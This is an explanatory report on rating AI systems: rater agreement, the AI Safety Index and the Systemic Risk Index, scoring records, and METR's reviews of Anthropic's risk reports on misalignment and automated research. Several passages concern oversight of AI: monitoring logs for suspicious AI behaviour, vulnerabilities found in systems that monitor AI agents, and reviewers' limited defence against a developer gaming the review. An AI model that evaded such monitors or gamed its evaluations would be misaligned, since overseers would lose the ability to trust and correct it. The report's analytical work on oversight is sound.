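Agreement was much worse in a study of chatbots' answers about mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four language models. The psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity and likelihood of harm. They had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute training session in which they practised on other examples and discussed their differences. They didn't know which model wrote each answer.

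The main statistic was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. By a common guide, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or higher is excellent. The pooled ICC was 0.269, and the ICCs for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

Raters can give similar scores and still have a low ICC. If all the answers are of similar quality, even small differences between raters will outweigh the real differences between answers. On average, the psychiatrists' scores were only about half a point from their shared mean.

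They differed widely, though, on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", the factor that covers whether the chatbot is clear about its limitations. One psychiatrist's average was 3.8 and another's was 2.1. The stricter one gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one accepted an answer in which the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy.

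Alpha for this factor was −0.203, which means agreement was worse than chance. A steady difference in standards is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater always gives a 4 and another always gives a 2, they disagree every time, while shuffled ratings would sometimes pair a 4 with a 4. The negative alpha therefore doesn't show that one psychiatrist liked the answers that the other disliked.

Jafari and colleagues interpret the disagreement as one of principle. The most lenient psychiatrist looked first for direct harm, the strictest stressed users' cultural context, and the third cared most about whether a person would seek help. A cold but safe answer could therefore meet the first standard and fail the third. The interviews took place after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have made their reasons sound more orderly than they were, but carelessness does not easily explain a rule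 as consistent as the one about disclaimers.

According to the paper's abstract, raters disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In the detailed results, they disagreed slightly more about the reinforcing of hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts. They disagreed least about answers on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, at 0.461. Disagreement does seem to be greater where a mistake could be fatal, but the difference is about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Agreement was poor on every factor, which is more worrying than that difference.

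The psychiatrists also hardly separated severity from likelihood. Their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that they moved together perfectly. A risk matrix that used both scores would in effect count one impression twice. The meaning of the scores is also unclear, because 5 is the best score in the paper's methods but the most harm in its results, so it is hard to know whether the strictest psychiatrist saw the most harm in the answers or the least.

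Averaging helps with some of this disagreement. The mean of the three psychiatrists' scores has an estimated reliability of 0.525, and by the standard formula the mean of nine such raters would reach about 0.77. A larger panel would make the average more repeatable, but it wouldn't settle whether a chatbot has to announce that it is an AI. A score of 3, halfway between the two positions, would match neither psychiatrist's standard.

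### Whether explicit criteria produce agreement

Other raters have agreed closely when using a short rubric. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) scored how fully developers and outside researchers report on seven subjects, such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. A document gets 0 if it reports no evaluation of the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the scoring, and two of them independently scored each item in two samples. Alpha was 0.75 on 140 items from reports that developers published with their models, and 0.83 on 250 items from later sources. Across both samples, 85.4% of the pairs of scores matched exactly and 96.2% were within one point.

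CVSS has more detailed instructions than any of these rubrics, but its users still rate inconsistently. Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 of them for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found that they answered some of the standard questions differently even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up, 59 participants rescored flaws from the main study, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. The share of ratings that changed may be much smaller. For example, if each person rescored four flaws and had a one-in-four chance of changing each rating, about 68% of people would change at least one. Even so, differences in professional philosophy can't explain these changes, because each person's new ratings were compared with their own earlier ones.

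The tasks behind these results had little in common:

| Study | What raters judged | Exact agreement | Chance-corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviv and colleagues | Features of an attack that someone else had described | 92.3% | Alpha 0.80 |
| Reuel and colleagues | How much detail a document gives | 85.4% | Alpha 0.75 and 0.83 |
| Huang and colleagues | How well files prove that a safeguard exists | 60.0% | Weighted kappa 0.73 |
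| Jafari and colleagues | How good or harmful an answer is | Not comparable (three raters) | Alpha 0.15 |

All four studies gave raters written criteria, so such criteria are not enough to produce agreement. The psychiatrists had the most documented training and agreed least. But the table can't show how much criteria help, because the studies also differ in their raters, scales and material, and none had a comparison group without a rubric. A fair test would give the same chatbot conversations to two randomly chosen groups of similar raters, one with a detailed rubric and one with only a broad question.

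The pattern suggests that raters agreed more when they checked for something on the page, such as a benchmark result or a description of the method, than when they decided whether something was adequate. The assessors of code repositories were in between. They agreed when a file settled the matter and argued when they had to interpret a description.

A rubric can turn the second kind of question into the first. If the psychiatrists' rubric had asked only whether the answer reminds the user that it comes from an AI, they would probably have agreed almost every time, but they would all have been applying the strictest psychiatrist's standard. Whoever wrote the rubric would have settled the dispute for them, and a reader of the scores would be less likely to notice it.

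### Agreement is not validity

Suppose the district scores the homework chatbot on whether its reply to a distressed pupil contains a helpline number. Any two raters will agree on the score, but a chatbot that adds the number to every reply will get a perfect score even if it never recognises distress.

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their scores for social-impact reporting, which measure how much detail a document gives, not how good the evaluation was. Meta averages 2.75 out of 3 for its reporting on environmental impact, compared with 0 for Anthropic. These scores are reliable evidence of how much each company disclosed, but they don't show whose models use less energy.

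The same answers can make a threat Medium under AIVSS's averaging rule and High under version 0.8. If all eight raters had answered every question identically, they would have agreed completely under both formulas, but their agreement would not have helped anyone choose between Medium and High.

Low agreement is more informative than high agreement, because a rating that depends heavily on who did the scoring can't be a good measure of the product. Readers of the AI Safety Index can't check how far its reviewers agreed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

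### Two indexes, nine companies

Another organisation's Systemic Risk Index, which scores models on how they respond to harmful requests, covers the same nine companies as the institute, so the two sets of results can be compared. The ranks below come from the overall scores published by the Future of Life Institute and by Emmerson and colleagues.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Systemic Risk Index | Difference | Squared |
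|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 7 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For n companies without ties, the formula is:

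correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 30, so the correlation is 1 − 180 ÷ 720, or 0.75.

All of this apparent agreement comes from the two companies at the top and the two at the bottom. For the five in the middle, the correlation is −0.5, so a company that does better in one index tends to do worse in the other. With only five companies, that could easily be a coincidence. Still, someone choosing between xAI, Google and Meta would reach opposite conclusions depending on which index they used.

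xAI accounts for more than half of the total of 30, and without it the correlation would be 0.88. Its third place is also rather fragile. The company scores follow the Systemic Risk Index's worst-case rule, under which xAI leads Z.ai by only 0.3 points. If each company instead gets the mean of its models' average-view scores, Z.ai leads by 81.3 to 79.4 and xAI falls to fourth. The correlation then rises slightly, to 0.78.

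### Scope, measurement and weights

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental and social records. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that publish such ratings in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), and found an average correlation of only 0.54. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 shared categories, estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category, and split the disagreement into three parts:

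| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies assess the same subject with different indicators | 56% |
| Scope | Agencies cover different subjects | 38% |
| Weights | Agencies give the same subjects different importance | 6% |

Nobody can calculate these shares for the two AI indexes, because there are only nine companies and the indexes have too few subjects in common. But the published results rule out weights as the explanation for xAI.

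In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have grades at least as high as xAI's in all six domains. No set of weights could put xAI ahead of any of them, so its best possible rank is fifth. In the Systemic Risk Index, xAI scores higher than Google, Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral on all four risks, so no set of weights could put it below fourth. Changing the weights therefore could not give xAI the same rank in both indexes.

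Differences in scope explain much of the disagreement. The AI Safety Index grades xAI on its governance, openness and plans for controlling very capable AI, none of which affects how Grok answers a test question. The sexual images that people made with Grok, which contributed to xAI's F for current harms, fall outside the four risks in the Systemic Risk Index. Scope probably also explains most of the gap between Meta's ranks, which are fourth overall in the AI Safety Index and seventh in the Systemic Risk Index. In the AI Safety Index, Meta is joint sixth for current harms, the domain closest to what the Systemic Risk Index tests.

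The two indexes also measure some of the same subjects differently, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The institute's reviewers looked at how xAI tests for such dangers and gave it a D- for risk assessment. The institute's summary criticises gaps in xAI's tests and the lack of any procedure linking dangerous results to release decisions. Emmerson and colleagues instead sent harmful requests to two Grok models, and xAI scored 71.2 on cyberattacks, higher than OpenAI's 67.9. Both findings can be true, since a company can have weak procedures and a model that refuses most of the requests in a test.

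The ratings also differ in date, which Berg and colleagues' three categories leave out. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, while the Systemic Risk Index came out in September, so some of the models behind the index's scores may have been newer.

Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect, in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This could also happen in the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers know which company they are grading and often grade it in several domains. Jafari and colleagues could hide the names of the models from their psychiatrists, but the institute can hardly hide the names of companies when its evidence includes well-known news stories. It could assign each reviewer to a single domain, which would at least prevent one person's overall impression of xAI from affecting several of the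 company's grades.

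## The written record behind a rating and outside review of it

A scoring record documents how a rater reached a rating. If it is complete, an outsider can repeat the work, or dispute one step without rejecting the rest. Some AI companies now publish long records of this kind about their own models, but keep some of the evidence in versions the public can't read.

### One entry in a scoring record

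Suppose the district takes up the second specialist's suggestion and tests the homework chatbot on fifty messages in which pupils only hint at self-harm. Its record for that one criterion might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Homework chatbot, version 3.2, pupil's account, default settings |
| Dates | Tested 9–11 November 2026, rated 13 November |
| Scope | Single text messages in English, pupils aged 13 to 16; no voice, images or long conversations |
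| Criterion | When a pupil hints at self-harm, does the reply point to help? |
| Weight and aggregation rule | No weights; the worst risk level for any harm becomes the overall rating |
| Evidence and source | 50 messages by two school counsellors, stored with the replies; 8 replies (16%) failed |
| Score | Severity "significant", likelihood "occasional", risk level High |
| Reason for the severity | A missed hint can delay help, but pupils have other ways to get it |
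| Missing evidence | The maker sent no data on its message filter, so the raters gave the filter no credit |
| Dissent | The second specialist considers the harm "severe", which would make the rating Unacceptable |
| Raters' interests | The district paid both; the first advised a competing company in 2024 |
| Sensitivity check | Counting three borderline passes as failures gives 11 of 50 (22%), "probable", Unacceptable |
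| Change log | 13 November: raised from Moderate to High after this test |
| Expires | At the next version or change of default settings, and in any case on 13 May 2027 |

In the three borderline replies, the chatbot offered sympathy and suggested talking to "someone", which the raters accepted as pointing to help. An outside reviewer who disagrees can read the stored replies and count them as failures, which would raise the rating by one level. More testing might also raise it, because 8 failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 29%, and "probable" starts at 20%.

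How a rater treats missing evidence can affect a score as much as a test result does. If a company answers eight of ten yes-or-no questions about its safeguards, six of them with "yes", it scores 75% when the rater leaves out the blanks, 60% when blanks count as "no" and 80% when they count as "yes". There are reasonable arguments for the first two methods, but a company with something to hide would prefer leaving out the blanks to counting them as "no", so a rater who leaves them out should at least show how many answers are missing.

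When a panel publishes only one grade, readers can easily miss that its members disagreed. The Future of Life Institute, for example, publishes one grade and keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential. The district's record includes the second specialist's objection in one line, so a parent can see that the whole dispute is over the word "severe".

In its playbook, NIST advises organisations to record how they chose their metrics, including those they considered but did not use. The district's record has no such entry. Without one, a rater could run several tests and publish only the most flattering result. If a poor chatbot takes five independent tests and has a 20% chance of passing each by luck, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one.

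NIST's guidance also calls for the district to give reasons for leaving a risk unmeasured. The district might write that it didn't measure emotional dependence because doing so would take months of observation. A reader could accept that reason and still decide that the chatbot isn't ready for lonely thirteen-year-olds. NIST also suggests comparing a system's performance before and after release, and asking how often someone should check that it is still accurate. The playbook is guidance, not law, and NIST plans to update it after revising the framework it is based on.

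### From model cards to STREAM

The documents that hold these records began as descriptions of data and models, not as ratings. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that electronics manufacturers supply with each component to state its operating limits. A dataset's creators would explain why they collected it, what it contains and which uses to avoid. Soon afterwards, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which covered a trained model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. NIST still gives both as examples of good practice.

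A model card can show that a model performs worse for one group than another, but it doesn't usually explain how to get from that result to a judgement about risk. System cards come closer to doing this. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023, and developers now use them to report on a model and its safeguards, including tests for dangerous capabilities and the reasons for releasing the model. But each company decides what to include, so readers may be unable to compare two cards' reports of the same test.

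Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues published STREAM in 2025 to deal with this problem. It is a standard for reporting evaluations, initially those of chemical and biological danger, with a three-page template. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and graded the test, which model they tested, how hard they tried to get its best performance, how people did on the same task, and how they interpreted the result.

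Suppose a company reports that its model scored 60% on a virology test. That score is much more alarming if human virologists average 40% than if they average 90%. If the model was tested with its safeguards on, it might also score 85% with them off, which is the figure that matters if someone steals the model. A reader who has only the 60% figure can't tell which of these cases applies. Fuller reporting would settle that, but it wouldn't fix a test that measures the wrong danger.

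### What the European rules require

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send a model report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, before they release a model that may pose systemic risks. In it, they describe the model, their tests and their safeguards, and justify their view that the remaining risks are acceptable. They also have to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They are also expected to provide any reports from outside evaluators and to update the model report when the justification weakens.

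These requirements are good, but the record is mainly for the regulator. Under the code, developers need to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. So a researcher who wants to repeat a test from a model report may never see the report.

Under the AI Act, a system for a use on the high-risk list, such as university admissions, can be exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts application forms into folders might qualify, unless it profiles applicants. A provider that claims this exemption must write down its reasons before putting the system on the market, show them to national authorities on request and register the system in an EU database.

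The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027, so providers don't have to produce these assessments yet. The European Commission also proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it. Registration matters for outside review because an authority can hardly ask for a company's reasons if it doesn't know the company has claimed an exemption.

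### Canada's public questionnaire

Canada's government publishes both the questions and the points for its Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Federal departments must complete the assessment before they use an automated system to make, or help make, administrative decisions such as who gets a benefit. It has over a hundred questions about the project, the algorithm, the data, the decision and its effects, and safeguards. For instance, a department gets 1 point if the effects of a decision are reversible and 4 if they are irreversible.

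The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, give the raw impact score. Safeguards count separately. If a department earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points, it deducts 15% from the raw score, and otherwise it deducts nothing. The result falls into one of four levels:

| Score | Level | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or none |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate |
| 51–75% | III | High |
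| 76–100% | IV | Very high |

For example, a benefits system with a raw score of 58% stays at 58% and Level III if it earns 79% of the safeguard points. If it earns 80%, its score drops to 49% and it moves to Level II. A person has to make the final decision at Levels III and IV but not at Level II. A department could reach the 80% threshold by adding a training course or a consultation that does little for applicants.

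Departments publish their completed questionnaires, so an outsider can find such a case. Someone who thinks that losing a benefit for six months is irreversible for a family that gets evicted can change the answer, recalculate the score and see whether the level changes. The format is strong on criteria, weights and aggregation but weak on evidence, because civil servants fill in the form about their own project, and a ticked box for "tested for bias" doesn't show how the test was done or what it found.

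### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic publishes risk reports that contain a great deal of evidence and argument but don't assign points. In them, the company assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and gives a verbal rating such as "very low". METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed parts of several of these reports with access to material that other readers didn't have.

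One section of the February 2026 report assessed the risk that AI could automate research and so speed up progress in AI or weapons. Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic's argument relied on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR objected to the survey's framing, coarse questions and small sample. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

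According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the survey covered 16 people, so each person is 6% of the sample. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, as many as one in five comparable employees might have disagreed. All 16 might also be wrong, since earlier METR research showed that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

METR accepted the rating because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. A reader who knew only that METR agreed would have missed this. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report as Anthropic first issued it and one that took account of planned corrections, and recommends the first. This is sensible because a review of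 the corrected text alone would have hidden the mistakes that led to the corrections.

### New evidence reopens a rating

Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, presents the company's case on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as eight numbered claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The numbering lets a critic challenge the argument one step at a time. The report lists limitations separately and includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. It is harder to know how much weight to give Claude's review, because the rated system is commenting on its own rating.

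Anthropic raised its risk level for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also retroactively downgraded its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, explains that for eleven months the company's filters for such requests didn't cover exchanges with contractors who rate the model's answers.

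When Anthropic set the February rating, it assumed a safeguard was fully in place, but part of it was missing. Nobody could have discovered this from the report, however carefully it was written, because Anthropic hadn't noticed. The company's decision to reopen the rating and give the reason is still valuable, because readers often can't tell why a published level has changed.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

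In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than in February, partly because its models had begun to reach the maximum score on the company's best tests. The public and private versions of the report also differed most on this risk.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company defines a threshold at which AI research becomes automated enough to call for stronger precautions. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other route is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

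- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress that it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The rate is also double the fastest that it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring still more acceleration.

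Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the company's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which gives a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

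With a factor of 1.97, the ninefold gain in Anthropic's example becomes 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at the threshold of two. No one can measure progress in AI precisely enough to tell these apart. "Less than two" was an accurate report of the central estimate, but a reader would reasonably have taken it to mean that the company was some way below the threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

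In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but they find that the private record supported a less comfortable description of the evidence than the one Anthropic had published. They also find it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that it hadn't.

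### METR's November assessment

METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how it worked. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Much of the published case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. These are METR's estimates of current progress as a multiple of the earlier rate:

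| Basis | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI with other choices of analysis | Not given | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 | Not given |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimates cover tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work could be slower.

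METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Whether that meets Anthropic's definition depends on the baseline. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would have risen to 1.2 times its old rate, and the current rate is only 1.67 times that. With the same 80% share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old rate to be double what it would have been without AI. Two people could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether the threshold has been met, because "the rate we'd expect" without AI is itself an estimate.

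Access clearly helped METR find out more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could explain the recent pattern as a single jump. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. Chan and Huamani report that METR could also confidently rule out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause.

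The public can't retrace most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. They could share their highest-level conclusions about risk, and they list important evidence that they could and couldn't discuss. Readers know that METR found no bottleneck that would soon stop the acceleration, but they can't see the analysis behind that finding. They also know that METR saw forecasts of future models' scores, but the forecast scores are not public.

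METR's staff didn't all read the redacted evidence in the same way, and METR discloses that much of it had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem for outside readers, who could more easily rely on METR's summary if the hidden data clearly supported one conclusion. When experts who have seen the data disagree, an outsider would want to know why.

### A threshold met by expectation

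Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, and based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner compared the three versions of the relevant passage:

| Filed | What Anthropic wrote about acceleration |
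|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past; it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It has met the threshold |

The last version also dropped the statement that no current model exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Only someone who compared three legal filings could see how the assessment had changed. Anthropic keeps a better record of changes to the policy itself. Its policy page lists dated versions with redlines (copies with the changes marked), and the company could publish its determinations in the same way.

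The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, seems to contradict the filing. Anthropic wrote in the card that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. According to Zinner, the card concerns one model, while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. Both statements can be true, but they show why a record has to state what was rated and the date.

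There is a good case for acting on expectations. By the time benchmark scores reveal an acceleration, the research that caused it is months old, and a company that waits for proof will take precautions too late. An unverifiable warning is also less worrying than an unverifiable reassurance, since Anthropic had little obvious reason to exaggerate this danger to investors. (It may have had some, because rapid progress also sounds like a strong business.)

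Outsiders can never find the decision mistaken, because the filing omits which future models it means, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them and by what date. With those three facts, a reader could compare the forecast with what had happened a year later. METR's assessment doesn't supply them, because it came out before the determination and the relevant forecasts are redacted.

The consequences of the rating are also unclear. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy lists plans for a company at this threshold, including keeping complete logs of critical AI development and using AI systems to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI. The plans also include further risk reports, reviewed by at least one disinterested outside party.

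### What "independently reviewed" can mean

METR's work for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 ranged from a brief reading of one document to months inside the company. The terms differed as much as the access did:

| Subject | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
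| Misalignment section of the August report (October) | The internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact any part; redacted nothing |
| Automated research section of the August report (November) | The private version and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Research acceleration (November) | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Same terms; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

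The first row comes from METR's summary of that evaluation (2026), and the second from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future.

The number of redactions is a poor way to rank these reviews because it depends partly on how much the reviewer saw. Anthropic had the most power over the October review and removed nothing from it, probably because the reviewers had seen only one document and had few secrets to reveal. The November study had the most redactions because METR had seen so much. A company could avoid redactions altogether by showing its reviewer very little, so a reader needs to know both what the reviewer saw and what the company cut.

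The record should also include METR's interests. METR takes no payment from the companies for this work and is funded by donations. It reports in its *Updates* that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its home page also discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models. The need to be invited back is probably a stronger pressure than money, because it gives a reviewer a reason to stay on good terms with the company it reviews. The right to disclose redactions is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill at the time.

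### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is commercial, but it also concerns safety. If rapid, AI-driven progress is dangerous, publishing what makes it work could spread the danger to companies with weaker precautions. Redactions can also keep security flaws private. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents found several new vulnerabilities, and a similar exercise at OpenAI revealed more. Publishing such flaws before someone fixes them would help attackers, and perhaps the agents as well.

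Publishing the details of a rating can also make it easier to game. Developers can train on published test messages, and a department that knows the safeguard threshold is 80% can aim for that figure. This is mainly a reason to keep test items private. Publishing the criteria, the weights and the treatment of missing answers helps with gaming much less, and nobody can dispute the result without them.

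None of these reasons justifies the difference between the two versions of the August report. Admitting that acceleration might already exceed a factor of two would not have taught a competitor how to achieve it. Anthropic could also have given a range, such as "probably between 1.5 and 2.5", if that was its view, and kept every underlying figure private. A developer seldom needs to hide how uncertain its conclusion is, even though it often has good reason to keep the evidence secret.

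Confidential access is the obvious compromise, but its value depends on the details. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and the unredacted draft, which lets a reviewer judge whether the public version gives a fair impression. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the reviewers could state that no redaction was important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. Such a statement does the companies no harm and helps readers judge how far the published evidence supports the result.

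Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full November report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators or a regulator could compel a company to answer, which METR can't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has instead called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has backed the idea. Those evaluators would still need the right to publish conclusions the company doesn't like.

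Anthropic could also deposit its forecasts for future models with a third party, to be published a year or so later. By then the forecasts would be of little use to competitors, and anyone could compare them with what happened.

Even a reviewer with full access usually starts from data the company supplies. After its 2025 pilot review, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the process. Interviews and direct tests of the models make deception harder, but a reviewer can't ask about an experiment nobody mentions. Confidential access also makes the reviewer a target for attackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

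## What non-specialist readers understand from a rating

Few parents will read a scoring record. They see "High Risk" on a website or a C+ in a news story and act on that. Researchers have only recently begun to test what people understand from labels and warnings on AI systems, and most of the studies measure trust or satisfaction, which are easier to ask about than understanding.

### What each format keeps

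Every published format throws away part of the record.

| Format | What the reader gets | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Letter grade, such as C+ | A verdict on a familiar scale | The reasons, and whether a C is good enough |
| Five-level scale, such as Minimal to Unacceptable | A verdict in words | How close the product came to the next level |
| Colour label | A warning that works at a glance | A clear order for the middle colours |
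| Number, such as 73.5 | Small differences between products | Whether those differences exceed the margin of error |
| One-page card | The main risks and safeguards | The evidence for each entry |
| Dashboard with rows that open | The tests behind a grade | A quick answer, once the rows are open |

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research which found that red reliably makes people see more risk, but that people find it hard to tell whether orange or yellow signals more risk.

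In *AI Risk Assessments*, Common Sense Media describes its reviews as "nutrition" labels for AI. The comparison suits the full reviews, which list a product's strengths and limitations, better than it suits the risk level at the top. Shoppers can use the grams of sugar on a nutrition label to judge a food for themselves, but "High Risk" gives readers a judgement without the information behind it.

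### VDE SPEC 90012

The German engineering association VDE tried to link a simple label to facts that an inspector can check. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out the scheme, also known as VDE SPEC 90012. Companies such as Bosch, Siemens and SAP and several universities helped develop it. Its scale from A to G copies the energy labels on household appliances, according to VDE (2022).

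VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. Each step is more concrete than the one before:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Transparency |
| Criterion | Documentation of data sets |
| Indicator | Is the data's origin documented? |
| Observable for an A | Structured datasheets with details of who collected the data, how they did it and how they handled it |
| Observable for a G | No documentation |

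A product gets a separate grade for each of five values (transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability) but no overall grade. Hallensleben, who led the project, gives "Privacy A, Transparency D, Fairness B" as an example of what a buyer might see.

The observables are the best part of the scheme because a second inspector can look for the same datasheets, which should make it easier for inspectors to agree on a grade.

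The rule for combining grades is weaker. The inspector converts each grade to a number, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G, then averages the numbers and rounds to a whole number. Some indicators are necessary conditions, so a G on one of them gives the whole criterion a G. But a G on one criterion doesn't force a G when the criteria are combined. Transparency has four criteria, and a product that fails one completely (a G) but gets an A on the other three gets a C for transparency, because its average of 1.5 rounds to 2.

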